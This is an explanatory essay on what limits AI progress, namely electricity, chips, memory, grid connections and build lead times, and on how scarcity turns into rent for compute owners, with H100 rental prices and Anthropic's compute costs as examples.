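# Bottlenecks on AI progress and the value they give their owners: electricity, chips, data transfer and testing time

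## What AI progress needs and what makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck on AI progress is an input whose shortage currently limits how fast AI systems improve, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. The usual candidates are electricity, advanced chips, the memory and cables that move data between chips, and testing time. Engineers can copy a finished program in seconds, but a power station or a chip factory takes years to build. This gives unusual leverage to whoever can decide who gets a scarce input and on what terms.

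Much of the interest in bottlenecks comes from the possibility of a capability explosion (usually called an "intelligence explosion" in the literature), a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating. AI systems already do a good part of this research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, they did 1% of its research and development work with people giving only broad direction, and by August they did 26% of it that way.

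Chan and colleagues also estimate that one leading developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs. If that happens, skilled labor will no longer be scarce in AI research, and the other things the research needs will matter a great deal.

### Three uses of compute

AI progress needs compute above all. "Compute" can mean either the capacity to do calculations, measured in operations per second, or the total number of operations used. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that this would take about 400 million years if every person on Earth did one operation a second. Companies do it in months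 by using hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

A developer can spend this compute on the final training run, experiments or inference. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. In earlier experiments, researchers try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that nobody outside the company sees. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or do work, which now includes research on the model's own successor.

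Experiments cost AI companies far more than final training runs do, though people outside the industry tend to overlook them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending in order to go public. These are shares of spending. The final run's share of the calculations performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The sample is also only three companies, and the estimate for each has wide error bars.

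Inference also uses a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference, with a larger share going to research in 2024. The three uses largely compete for the same machines, so a company whose product suddenly becomes popular has to find more accelerators or take some from its researchers.

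### From the power plant to the research result

The physical chain starts with electricity, which data centers draw from the grid or from on-site generators, typically gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies turned to on-site generation because they could not get enough grid connections. A data center is a group of buildings full of computers and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of an ordinary rack. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the equipment. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power that an AI data center consumes goes to the chips themselves.

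Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design the accelerators, and a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of them. TSMC depends on EUV tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside an accelerator and feed it data quickly. Researchers, human or automated, then use the accelerators to test ideas and build the ones that work into the next final training run.

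Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that chip output grows only as fast as the slowest of these links. Finished chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot supply enough power. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest link in late 2025. By May 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS was describing chip production as a binding constraint on the whole build-out (*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, 2026). AI developers often control very little of this. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

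### Limits and delays

A recipe shows what makes an input a bottleneck. If a batch of pancakes takes two eggs and 200 grams of flour, the number of batches is the smaller of the eggs divided by 2 and the grams of flour divided by 200. A cook with six eggs and a kilogram of flour can make three batches, with 400 grams of flour left over. More flour would not help, because eggs are the bottleneck. Four more eggs would allow two more batches and use up the flour, and any eggs beyond that would be no use until the cook got more flour. The bottleneck can therefore move from one input to another, and the usefulness of each input depends on how much of the others is available.

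Real recipes allow some substitution. A cook short of eggs may manage with mashed banana, and a researcher short of compute may manage with smaller experiments and more careful thought. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the strict recipe. Inputs are called complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, adding more of one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit if the elasticity is below 1, but there is no limit if it is 1 or more.

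It also matters whether the cook can get more eggs. If the shop opens in the morning, the shortage is a delay. Other limits are permanent, but a permanent limit need not be a tight one. The speed of light will never change, yet it hardly slows chatbots, because a signal in a cable covers the 10,000 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a language model takes on the order of 10 seconds to write a thousand words.

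Most shortages in AI are temporary. They last for the lead time, which is the time from deciding to add capacity to having it in use. But if a capability explosion is over before the new capacity is in use, the shortage limits it as much as a permanent one would. Such an explosion might be fast, which is why lead times get so much attention in the debate.

### How long it takes to add capacity

Epoch AI estimated the lead times for the main pieces of AI infrastructure in a 2025 essay. The only figure for medicine is indirect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from 2025, observes that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development. That implies a new drug takes about five years or more, including the laboratory work before trials.

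| Addition | Typical lead time | Variation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software on existing chips | Almost none | 3 months or more if it needs a new full training run | Chan and colleagues |
| Large data center | 1–2 years | 122 days at the fastest; 4–5 years for one very large site | Epoch AI |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years | 2–6 years for large US plants in the past | Epoch AI |
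| Chip factory | 4–5 years | About 2 years for a major upgrade of an existing one | Epoch AI |
| New drug, through clinical trials | About 5 years or more | Depends on regulators | Inferred from Epoch AI |

These lead times can shrink when a builder is willing to spend more or to expose people nearby to harm. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Part of the speed came from gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide in the surrounding area spiked.

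Epoch AI's essay argues that lead times lengthen as projects grow. A laboratory that wants less than $30 million of compute can rent it within days. Between $30 million and $1 billion, it has to buy accelerators, which takes about half a year. At around $3 billion it needs a new data center, at $10 billion to $30 billion a very large one with its own power plant, and at $300 billion the world needs new chip factories. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once on uncertain returns, so they build in steps and check the earnings after each one. Longer lead times delay each check. At the time of the essay, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

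The argument has weaknesses, and Epoch AI names several. Developers can seek permits before they have funding, better forecasts of returns could let investors commit sooner, and a government could pay to speed up the process. Automated construction might also help, though this is speculative.

### Explosions on fixed hardware and explosions that build more

Because software and hardware improve at such different speeds, writers distinguish two kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software-driven explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data, and run them on chips that are already installed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines this as a case where the amount of hardware stays constant. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, so a fixed set of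 chips can do twice the work after half a year. In a hardware-expanding explosion, AI systems also speed up the design and production of chips and the building of data centers and power plants.

New power plants and chip factories would not be bottlenecks in the software-driven case, because it would be over before they opened. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates of how research effort pays off, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. By then, a chip factory begun on the first day would be about a third finished. Four things could hold back such an explosion: the compute available for experiments, the months that a training run takes, a lack of suitable data, or a hard task that AI systems cannot yet do. Electricity and chips would still matter, but each company would have to rely on the supply it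 had when the process started.

In the hardware-expanding case, the whole chain matters again, as do the lead times in the table, and whoever can add capacity soonest gains an advantage. Clinical trials limit how soon a more capable AI can change medicine, but they don't constrain AI research in either case.

The separation would be less clean in practice. Forethought concedes that the amount of hardware would still grow, because chips and buildings ordered earlier would keep coming into use. The amount added would depend on how fast the industry is already building.

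### The pace of the build-out in late 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew faster, at roughly 6 times a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

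The figure describes a flow, the new capacity added each quarter, and not the stock of everything installed. If the flow keeps growing at that rate the stock ends up growing at the same rate, and about three fifths of all AI compute is then less than a year old. In electrical terms the world's AI compute drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. (A gigawatt is one billion watts.)

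The slowdown that Epoch AI expected in 2025 has not arrived among the leading developers. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its computing power grew even more, roughly fourfold, because newer chips do more per watt. In November 2026, *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running collection of its measurements, showed Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above the 2.2-fold in the earlier forecast. However, these companies have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which they can do only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their share can keep growing this way for only a few more years. Epoch AI concludes that the whole build-out would eventually have to accelerate for their growth to continue.

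### Would the limits stop an explosion?

Researchers disagree widely about this. Forethought expects a fixed stock of compute and long training runs to slow a software-driven explosion but not necessarily prevent it, since more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. The futurist Ramez Naam is far more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that, on current data, the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argues that accelerating progress would require exponentially more compute and money. Chan and colleagues consider an explosion consistent with the evidence, but they call the evidence on compute mixed and find no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

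Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports on a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Skeptics answered that the company's spending on compute had been growing faster still. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The two sides may be talking about different things, because training is only one of the three uses of compute, and a company that is spending more overall may be running many more experiments.

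*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much the answer depends on the experiments that AI research requires. In its baseline model, compute and research labor are strong substitutes, so an explosion could proceed without more chips. In an alternative model, where experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, the two are almost perfect complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other.

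## How scarcity turns into income for an owner

When accelerators are scarce, people who already own some can earn far more from them than the machines cost. For this to happen, better AI has to increase demand for compute, the extra demand has to raise the price, and the owners have to be free to charge it.

Suppose the world has 1,000 accelerators for rent, spread among many small owners. Each accelerator costs $1.40 an hour to buy, house and run, including an ordinary return on the money invested. Renters have work worth $6 an hour per machine for 600 machines, $2.40 for another 400, and $1.50 for 500 more. There are too few machines for all this work, so the renters bid against each other. The price can climb to $2.40, the most that the last renters to get a machine will pay. Renters with $6 uses pay $2.40 too, since they can go to another owner. Then a developer releases a better model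 that runs on the same machines and makes every use twice as valuable. The price can now climb to $4.80, although the owners have done nothing and their costs are still $1.40.

Economists call the difference scarcity rent. An owner receives this income above the cost of supplying the machines because nobody can supply more of them soon. If anyone could install another accelerator tomorrow for $1.40 an hour, builders would keep adding them until the price fell to about $1.40 and the rent disappeared.

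The first step, from better AI to higher demand for compute, is not guaranteed. When more efficient algorithms halve the time a job takes, the customer needs half as many machines for it. Demand then grows only if people find enough new work to more than replace what was saved, as they have so far.

### Rent, monopoly profit and windfall

High income from a scarce input can be monopoly profit rather than scarcity rent. Before the better model arrived, a single owner of all 1,000 accelerators could have rented them all out at $2.40 and taken in $2,400 an hour, or charged $6, rented out only 600, and taken in $3,600. The 400 machines left idle at the higher price are the sign of monopoly pricing. An owner who earns pure scarcity rent has everything in use and would rent out more at the current price if they could, while a monopolist holds capacity back, or declines to build it, to keep the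 price up. A company with few rivals in a market already short of supply may well earn both kinds of income.

A windfall depends on when the owner bought. Someone who installed an accelerator expecting to rent it out for $2 an hour and now gets $4.80 has had a windfall. If they sell it, the price will already reflect the higher rent, so the buyer will earn only an ordinary return, even though renters pay the same as before. A high rental price is therefore weak evidence that someone who buys today will do well.

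### How much of the income the scarce input gets

The standard tool for this question is the constant-elasticity production function. Call the abundant input A, the fixed input B, output Y, and the elasticity of substitution σ. Then:

Y = [(1 − w) × A^ρ + w × B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how much B matters to production. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula takes its limiting form, Y = A^(1−w) × B^w. If each input earns its marginal product, which is the extra output that one more unit would add, then B's share of all income is:

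Share of B = w × (B/Y)^ρ

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the same formula for the shares of capital and labor in an economy, but includes the weights in the productivity of each input.

In this example, the weights are equal (w = 0.5), B stays at 1, and A rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1, and B earns half of it whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. A^ρ falls to 0.01 while B^ρ stays at 1, so their average is 0.505 and output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. B's share rises to 0.5/0.505, or 99%, so its income is 1.96, about 3.9 times the original 0.5. The table gives the results for this and two higher elasticities.

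| Elasticity | Output when A = 100 | B's share of income | Growth in B's income, fixed output price | Growth in B's income, fixed total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.9-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10-fold | None |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 5.5-fold | Falls by 82% |

The owner of a severe bottleneck receives nearly all the income from output, but that output has almost stopped growing. At an elasticity of 0.5, a further tenfold rise in A, from 100 to 1,000, would add less than 2% to B's income. At an elasticity of 2, the earlier rise in A to 100 makes the economy grow thirtyfold, but largely by using A in place of B, so B's owner gets a small share of the income. With a fixed output price, B's owner earns the most in this example when the elasticity is close to 1, because other inputs can't easily replace B and its shortage doesn't stop growth.

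The owner of a severe bottleneck can earn much more by adding capacity. If A is 100 and the elasticity is 0.5, doubling B from 1 to 2 would almost double both output and the income that goes to B. Lead times therefore matter a lot to owners, as well as to everyone waiting for supply. An owner who can expand a year before the others collects the high price on a larger quantity.

The calculation assumes competitive pricing. A monopolist could take more than the marginal product, and an owner bound by an old contract or a price regulation would get less. The calculation also assumes that the price of the output stays the same as output grows. This is a strong assumption for AI, because prices for a given level of performance have been falling fast. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which customers spend a fixed total however much they get. B's income then follows its share,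 and the ranking changes completely. The severe bottleneck becomes the best thing to own, and the owner of an input that others can easily replace loses most of the income. Whether total spending on AI keeps rising therefore matters about as much as the elasticity.

### Who earns the rent as more work becomes automatic

Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit output as the eggs did in the pancake recipe. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In such an economy, the fast-improving machines become cheap, and much of the gain goes to whoever does the slow tasks.

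Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving at the historical rate, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines doing the same tasks would soon have run into weak links. One weakness of the estimate is that Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks became automated by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

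Until then, owning compute does not guarantee a large income. If compute becomes abundant while skilled people, electricity or laboratory time stays scarce, compute is input A in the table, and the owners of the scarce inputs collect the rent.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies what happens once AI systems can do every kind of work, given enough compute. He defines bottleneck work as work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and whose price rises without limit if it doesn't. Energy production and scientific research are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of it. He argues that as compute becomes plentiful, it becomes worthwhile to automate all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not expand it enough to sustain growth. Wages then settle at or below the cost of the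 compute that could replace the worker, and the share of national income that goes to compute approaches 100%.

Unlike in a shortage, the price of a unit of compute in Restrepo's model settles at a constant level. Total income from compute keeps growing because the amount of compute does, and somebody has to pay to build the additions. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't model construction costs, so we can't tell from the result how much of this income would be rent. Nearly all of an economy's income could go to compute while each new data center earned its builder only an ordinary return.

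The result also depends on the assumption that machines can do all bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops this assumption for some physical work. If machines can never do an essential physical task, and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is 1, the people who do the task keep a constant share of income forever. If machines can do the task but need a great deal of compute, the share lasts only until compute becomes plentiful enough. That takes about 92 years in Bara's numerical example, where compute grows by only 22% a year. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in AI chip sales, it would take about 20 years.

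*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) finds, in a simulation, that a fixed supply of chips is not enough to keep them valuable as algorithms improve. Their rent also depends on whether people want more AI output than the chips can produce. In one version of the model, demand for AI output has leveled off. Every chip is in use, but better algorithms make the demand ever cheaper to meet, and competition drives the rent on compute from 64 units almost to zero. In the other version, the chips cap total output and customers would buy more if they could, so the rent rises from 446 units to 607. The units are arbitrary and the two versions start from different assumptions, so only the directions of change are meaningful.

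Song also considers other scarce things, such as land, and finds that automation raises their rents only if people spend less in total on the automated good. If the price of AI output halves and people buy 50% more of it, they spend less on AI and have more left to bid for land. If they buy three times as much, they spend more on AI and have less left for everything else. In Song's model, once spending on AI has settled, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset, so a person with a modest income can still get a large share of the good by owning some of the asset.

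### What an H100 is worth

The rental market for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is a real-world test of these ideas. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, discusses it in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running an H100 in a large installation costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. This includes the chip, server, network, data center, spare parts, staff and cost of credit, and assumes the chip is worthless at the end. A typical contract in 2024 paid about $2 an hour. By early 2026, when many of these chips were about two years old, Patel had seen AI developers sign contracts for another two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour.

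That is odd, because chips normally lose value quickly. Patel describes two ways of valuing an old chip. One is to compare it with its replacements. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips while raising the price by much less. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an H100 than for the same amount of computing on a new chip. By this method, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026, when Blackwell chips are on sale in large numbers, and about $0.70 in 2027, after the Rubin generation arrives.

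The other way is to value the chip by what a customer can earn with it. New chips are in short supply, so a customer who gives up an H100 may not be able to replace it. Patel points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is far better than its GPT-4 from 2023 and also cheaper to run, so the same H100 now produces more and better text. Patel concludes that an H100 was worth more in March 2026 than three years earlier.

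A rough calculation shows how much the owner's income differs between these two views. At $1.40 an hour, five years of an H100 cost about $61,000. Suppose the owner rents it out without a break, at $2 an hour for the first two years. If the price then follows Patel's falling path ($1 for a year and $0.70 for two), the chip brings in about $56,000 in total and the owner loses money. If the price is $2.40 for the last three years instead, the chip brings in about $98,000, and the owner earns $1 an hour above cost in those three years. The size of the windfall depends on what the owner expected in 2024. For an owner who expected the price to fall to $1, it is $1.40 an hour.

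Accountants treat the same question as one of depreciation, the yearly loss in value that a company charges against its profits. The investor Michael Burry has argued that accelerators last three years or less in economic terms, so companies that spread the cost over five or six years overstate their profits. For a while, rental prices seemed to support his view. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found that the newer B200 chip cost clearly more than the H200 when it came on the market in September 2025, but by November so much supply had arrived that it rented for only $0.28 an hour more.

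Then demand surged, and the one-year H100 contract reached $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand accelerators of every model had sold out and that customers who had some refused to give them up. Rents kept rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in October 2026, showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. Every chip in the data rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had declined in a straight line over six years.

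The shortage seems to have raised rents for both the H200 and the newer B200. Tunguz notes that the gap between them widened again to $1.80 in the spring of 2026, and reads this as a sign that older chips lose value when new models call for new designs. But according to Ornn's figures, H200 rents have grown faster than B200 rents in percentage terms since January. Investors are not convinced that the shortage will last. In the same weeks, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialize in renting out accelerators, fell sharply over doubts about their debts.

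H100 rental prices vary widely in late 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide that the rental marketplace Akash updated in November, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour on demand and cites a median of $3.39 from one price aggregator. Amazon listed prepaid blocks of H100 time at $5.97 an hour in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). These are list prices for small or flexible customers, so they don't compare directly with Patel's $2.40, which a large customer got by committing to two or three years. Most of them are still well above the $1.40 an hour that the chip costs, and even further above the $1 that the replacement view implies for 2026.

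### Early contracts and last-minute compute

When chips become scarce, the gain sometimes goes to the customer renting them rather than to the owner. Patel says that over 98% of CoreWeave's capacity is under contracts of more than three years, so the company can't raise its prices on that capacity however scarce accelerators become. Its customers control the capacity and keep paying the old price for something that would now cost more.

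In Patel's account, this is how OpenAI got ahead of Anthropic in securing compute. OpenAI signed five-year deals with almost anyone who would build for it, including companies that had never built a data center. Anthropic committed to less than it thought it could use, for fear of going bankrupt if its revenue disappointed. When its revenue took off, it had to bid at current prices for capacity that was coming free as other customers' contracts ended. Ordering early also requires suppliers to believe that the buyer can pay, and for about four months they turned OpenAI away because they doubted that it could.

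Fast growth soon dilutes the advantage of an old contract. Patel expected OpenAI to go from 2 gigawatts to more than 6 during 2026. At least two thirds of its compute at the end of the year would then be new and bought at newer prices. This returns bargaining power to the cloud companies and to the chip and memory suppliers they depend on. Some owners choose not to use their bargaining power. Patel observes that ASML, which has no competitor in EUV tools, has never raised their price by more than their performance has improved.

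### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show what this costs a buyer. The company usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). This worked well at first, with revenue per dollar of compute rising from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company linked the rise to capacity it had bought in advance, but customer demand then exceeded the capacity it had booked.

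In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used short-term contracts for $5 billion worth of compute, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year agreements. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion in total on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute.

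That explanation is only partly convincing. The quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's adjusted figures, which leave out such items, are a better guide to the cost of the shortage. Adjusted operating profit rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. At 19%, it would have been about $0.7 billion higher. If expensive compute explains most of this decline, as Anthropic says, then $0.7 billion is a rough estimate of how much more the company paid that quarter because it hadn't booked compute earlier.

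Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, calculates that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72 between the two quarters. These figures imply that revenue grew by about $5.4 billion and compute spending by about $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with roughly $1.25 of extra revenue. This is a crude test of whether the last-minute compute was worth buying, because much of the compute goes to research that pays off later, if at all. But it suggests that Anthropic was approaching the position of the last buyer in the accelerator example, for whom another machine is worth only a little more than its price. Anthropic still expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

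Anthropic's customers and investors ultimately bear the cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took up at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that at least two thirds went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Customers therefore pay for much more than the compute that answers their questions, and the research they help fund competes for the same scarce machines.

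By November 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to compute and infrastructure, half of it due before December 2030. The largest amounts go to Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX ($120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion), according to Hindustan Times. Commitments this large protect the buyer from rising prices but make it, rather than the hardware's owners, bear the risk of a glut. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic would owe about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion even if it didn't use the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to earn the money back. In the third quarter, its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year.

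A signed contract doesn't guarantee that the compute will arrive, either. Some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on borrowed money to buy chips and fund construction. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, quote Anthropic's warning to investors that if this financing became unavailable or more expensive, suppliers might deliver the capacity late, charge more for it, reduce it or never provide it.

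## Electricity supply

In parts of the United States, a company can build a data center faster than it can connect one to the grid. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* puts construction at under two years and a grid connection at up to seven years in congested markets such as Northern Virginia. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute, and accelerators earn nothing without it, so companies will pay a lot for power they can have soon. Much of the debate about electricity is over whether paying more can secure it in time.

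### From the generator to the chip

The most important power plants are those a grid operator can rely on when demand peaks, and in the United States new ones are mostly gas plants. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) track 40,000 generating units for SemiAnalysis. They expect less than 10 gigawatts of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images show too few plants far enough into construction. Gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a gas plant takes at least four years to complete instead of about two. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated two to three years for very large plants. Combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam, burn the least fuel but take up to six years.

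Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build, and developers are adding over 20 gigawatts of each per year, but grid planners count much less than that as dependable. All the solar farms in a region produce at about the same hours, so adding another does little to relieve a shortage after sunset. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover shortages of up to four hours, the remaining risk is longer ones. Allowing for these limits, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year for all users, and data centers alone to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026.

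High-voltage lines must then carry the power to its users. Allianz calculates that projected demand would require about 8,000 kilometers of new lines a year, ten times the current pace, and considers the grid a tighter limit than generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues do not expect a major expansion of transmission until the 2030s.

A new site also needs permission to connect. The utility or grid operator has to check that nearby lines and substations can carry the load, and that the grid can handle it if the load suddenly disappears. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia disconnected 60 data centers at once, leaving 1,500 megawatts of surplus power that operators had to deal with quickly, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid*. Allianz reports that connection requests in the United States now total 1.84 terawatts, more than the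 country's entire generating capacity. Developers will never build many of these projects, but operators still have to study them.

Even an approved site has to wait for transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission line and the site, and breakers, which cut the current during a fault. Transformers for power plants take three to four years to arrive, as long as turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise, for example, 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay, although the developer may have had to post a large deposit or commit to paying for the power even if it doesn't use it.

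The last losses occur inside the data center. Patel adds 20–30% to the computing equipment's power draw to cover cooling and the losses from conversion and transmission. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the accelerators at about 40% of a site's power, since processors, memory and network equipment need some too. Cooling systems don't have the same years-long queue, though Patel mentions a shortage of plumbers. Better cooling can partly make up for a small connection. If a site with a 1.3-gigawatt connection cuts its overhead from 30% to 20%, it can run about 8% more computing equipment on the same power.

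### What a connected gigawatt is worth

In the March 2026 interview, Patel says that a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for roughly $10 billion a year. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, uses a range of $10 billion to $13 billion. They count only the power that the computing equipment draws, so the site needs about 1.25 gigawatts in total. Running all year, it uses:

1.25 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 10.95 billion kilowatt-hours

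At a high electricity price of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is $1.4 billion a year. That is what the Philadelphia utility PECO charges households for supply from December 2026, according to PhillyVoice's *Some PECO electric bills could increase on Dec. 1* (2026). A large customer would normally pay less than a household, and at an assumed 6 cents the bill is about $0.7 billion. Electricity therefore costs between 5% and 14% of what the compute rents for.

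Suppose a company has already bought the accelerators and is storing them in a warehouse until it gets power. In a year of waiting it loses at least $10 billion in rental income and saves at most $1.4 billion in electricity, so a connection one year sooner is worth at least $8.6 billion, or about $24 million a day. This somewhat overstates the loss, because chips that start a year late can also run a year longer, though by then they compete with better ones. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet loses only the income above its costs, since its money isn't tied up. In Patel's H100 example that was $1 of every $2.40, which would be about $4 billion a year if the same margin applied to the whole gigawatt.

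This is why AI companies hardly care what power costs. Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt to build, and he thinks data centers could afford $3,500. For a site that needs 1.25 gigawatts, paying the higher price would add $2.5 billion, or three months' rent, so the more expensive plant is the better choice if it starts more than three or four months sooner.

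### Generating power on site

Data centers can avoid relying on the grid by getting electricity from a power plant built next to them. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, but Patel counts 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Some adapt aircraft engines, and others make piston engines like those in trucks and ships. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cost somewhat more than a combined-cycle plant, but Bloom can expand production quickly. Solar panels with batteries are another option.

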